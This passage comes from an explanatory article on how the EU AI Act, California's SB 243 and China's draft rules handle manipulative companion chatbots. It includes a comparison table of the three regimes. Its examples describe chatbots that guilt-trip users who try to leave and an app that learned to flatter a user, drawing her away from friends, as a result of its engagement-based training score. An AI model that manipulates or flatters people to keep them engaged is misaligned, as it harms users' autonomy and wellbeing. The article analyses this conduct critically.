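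The EU's AI Act also reaches some unintended harm. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain AI systems that distort people's behaviour, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
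3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean a regulator does not have to prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. Recital 29, which helps courts interpret the article, adds that the company does not have to have intended significant harm. It makes an exception for distortion caused by factors outside the system that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled.

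The first condition is still hard to apply to harm without intent. "Purposefully manipulative" suggests that someone or something aims to manipulate, which does not describe well a model that learned guilt trips from fiction. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving might meet the second and third conditions, but ten more minutes of chat is hardly significant harm. Months of extra chat might be, if a regulator could show that the messages caused it.

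The homework assistant doesn't meet the article's first condition, because it gives honest answers to a student who knows what she is asking for. The article therefore doesn't apply, even if she fails to learn algebra.

California and China have made rules specifically for companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of the rules in December 2025, and companies need to check the draft's provisions against the final text.

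| | California, Senate Bill 243 | China, draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | A reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break, for users the company knows are minors | A reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, for all users |
| Dependence | No general duty to prevent it | Companies must not make addiction, or replacing social contact, a design goal |
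| Leaving | No specific rule | Companies must provide an easy exit and not obstruct users who want to leave |
| Crises | Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Companies must respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, with a human taking over |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Regulators supervise companies and can order changes |

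California's law mostly avoids the question of intent by requiring specific actions from companies. A company that omits a required reminder breaks the law whatever its reasons. The legislature dropped an earlier provision that would have addressed the cause of dependence more directly by barring companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement.

The Chinese draft addresses a company's aim, but a company can deny that dependence was its goal and say it wanted people to enjoy the service. It may never have discussed isolation. The rule against obstructing people who want to leave is easier to enforce because an inspector can say goodbye to the chatbot and see what it does.

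Time reminders miss many of these cases. The woman whose app learned to flatter her talks to it for 20 minutes a day, so she would never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours, even as she drifted away from her friends. A regulator would learn more by requiring the company to disclose the score it trains the app on and the period over which it measures that score.
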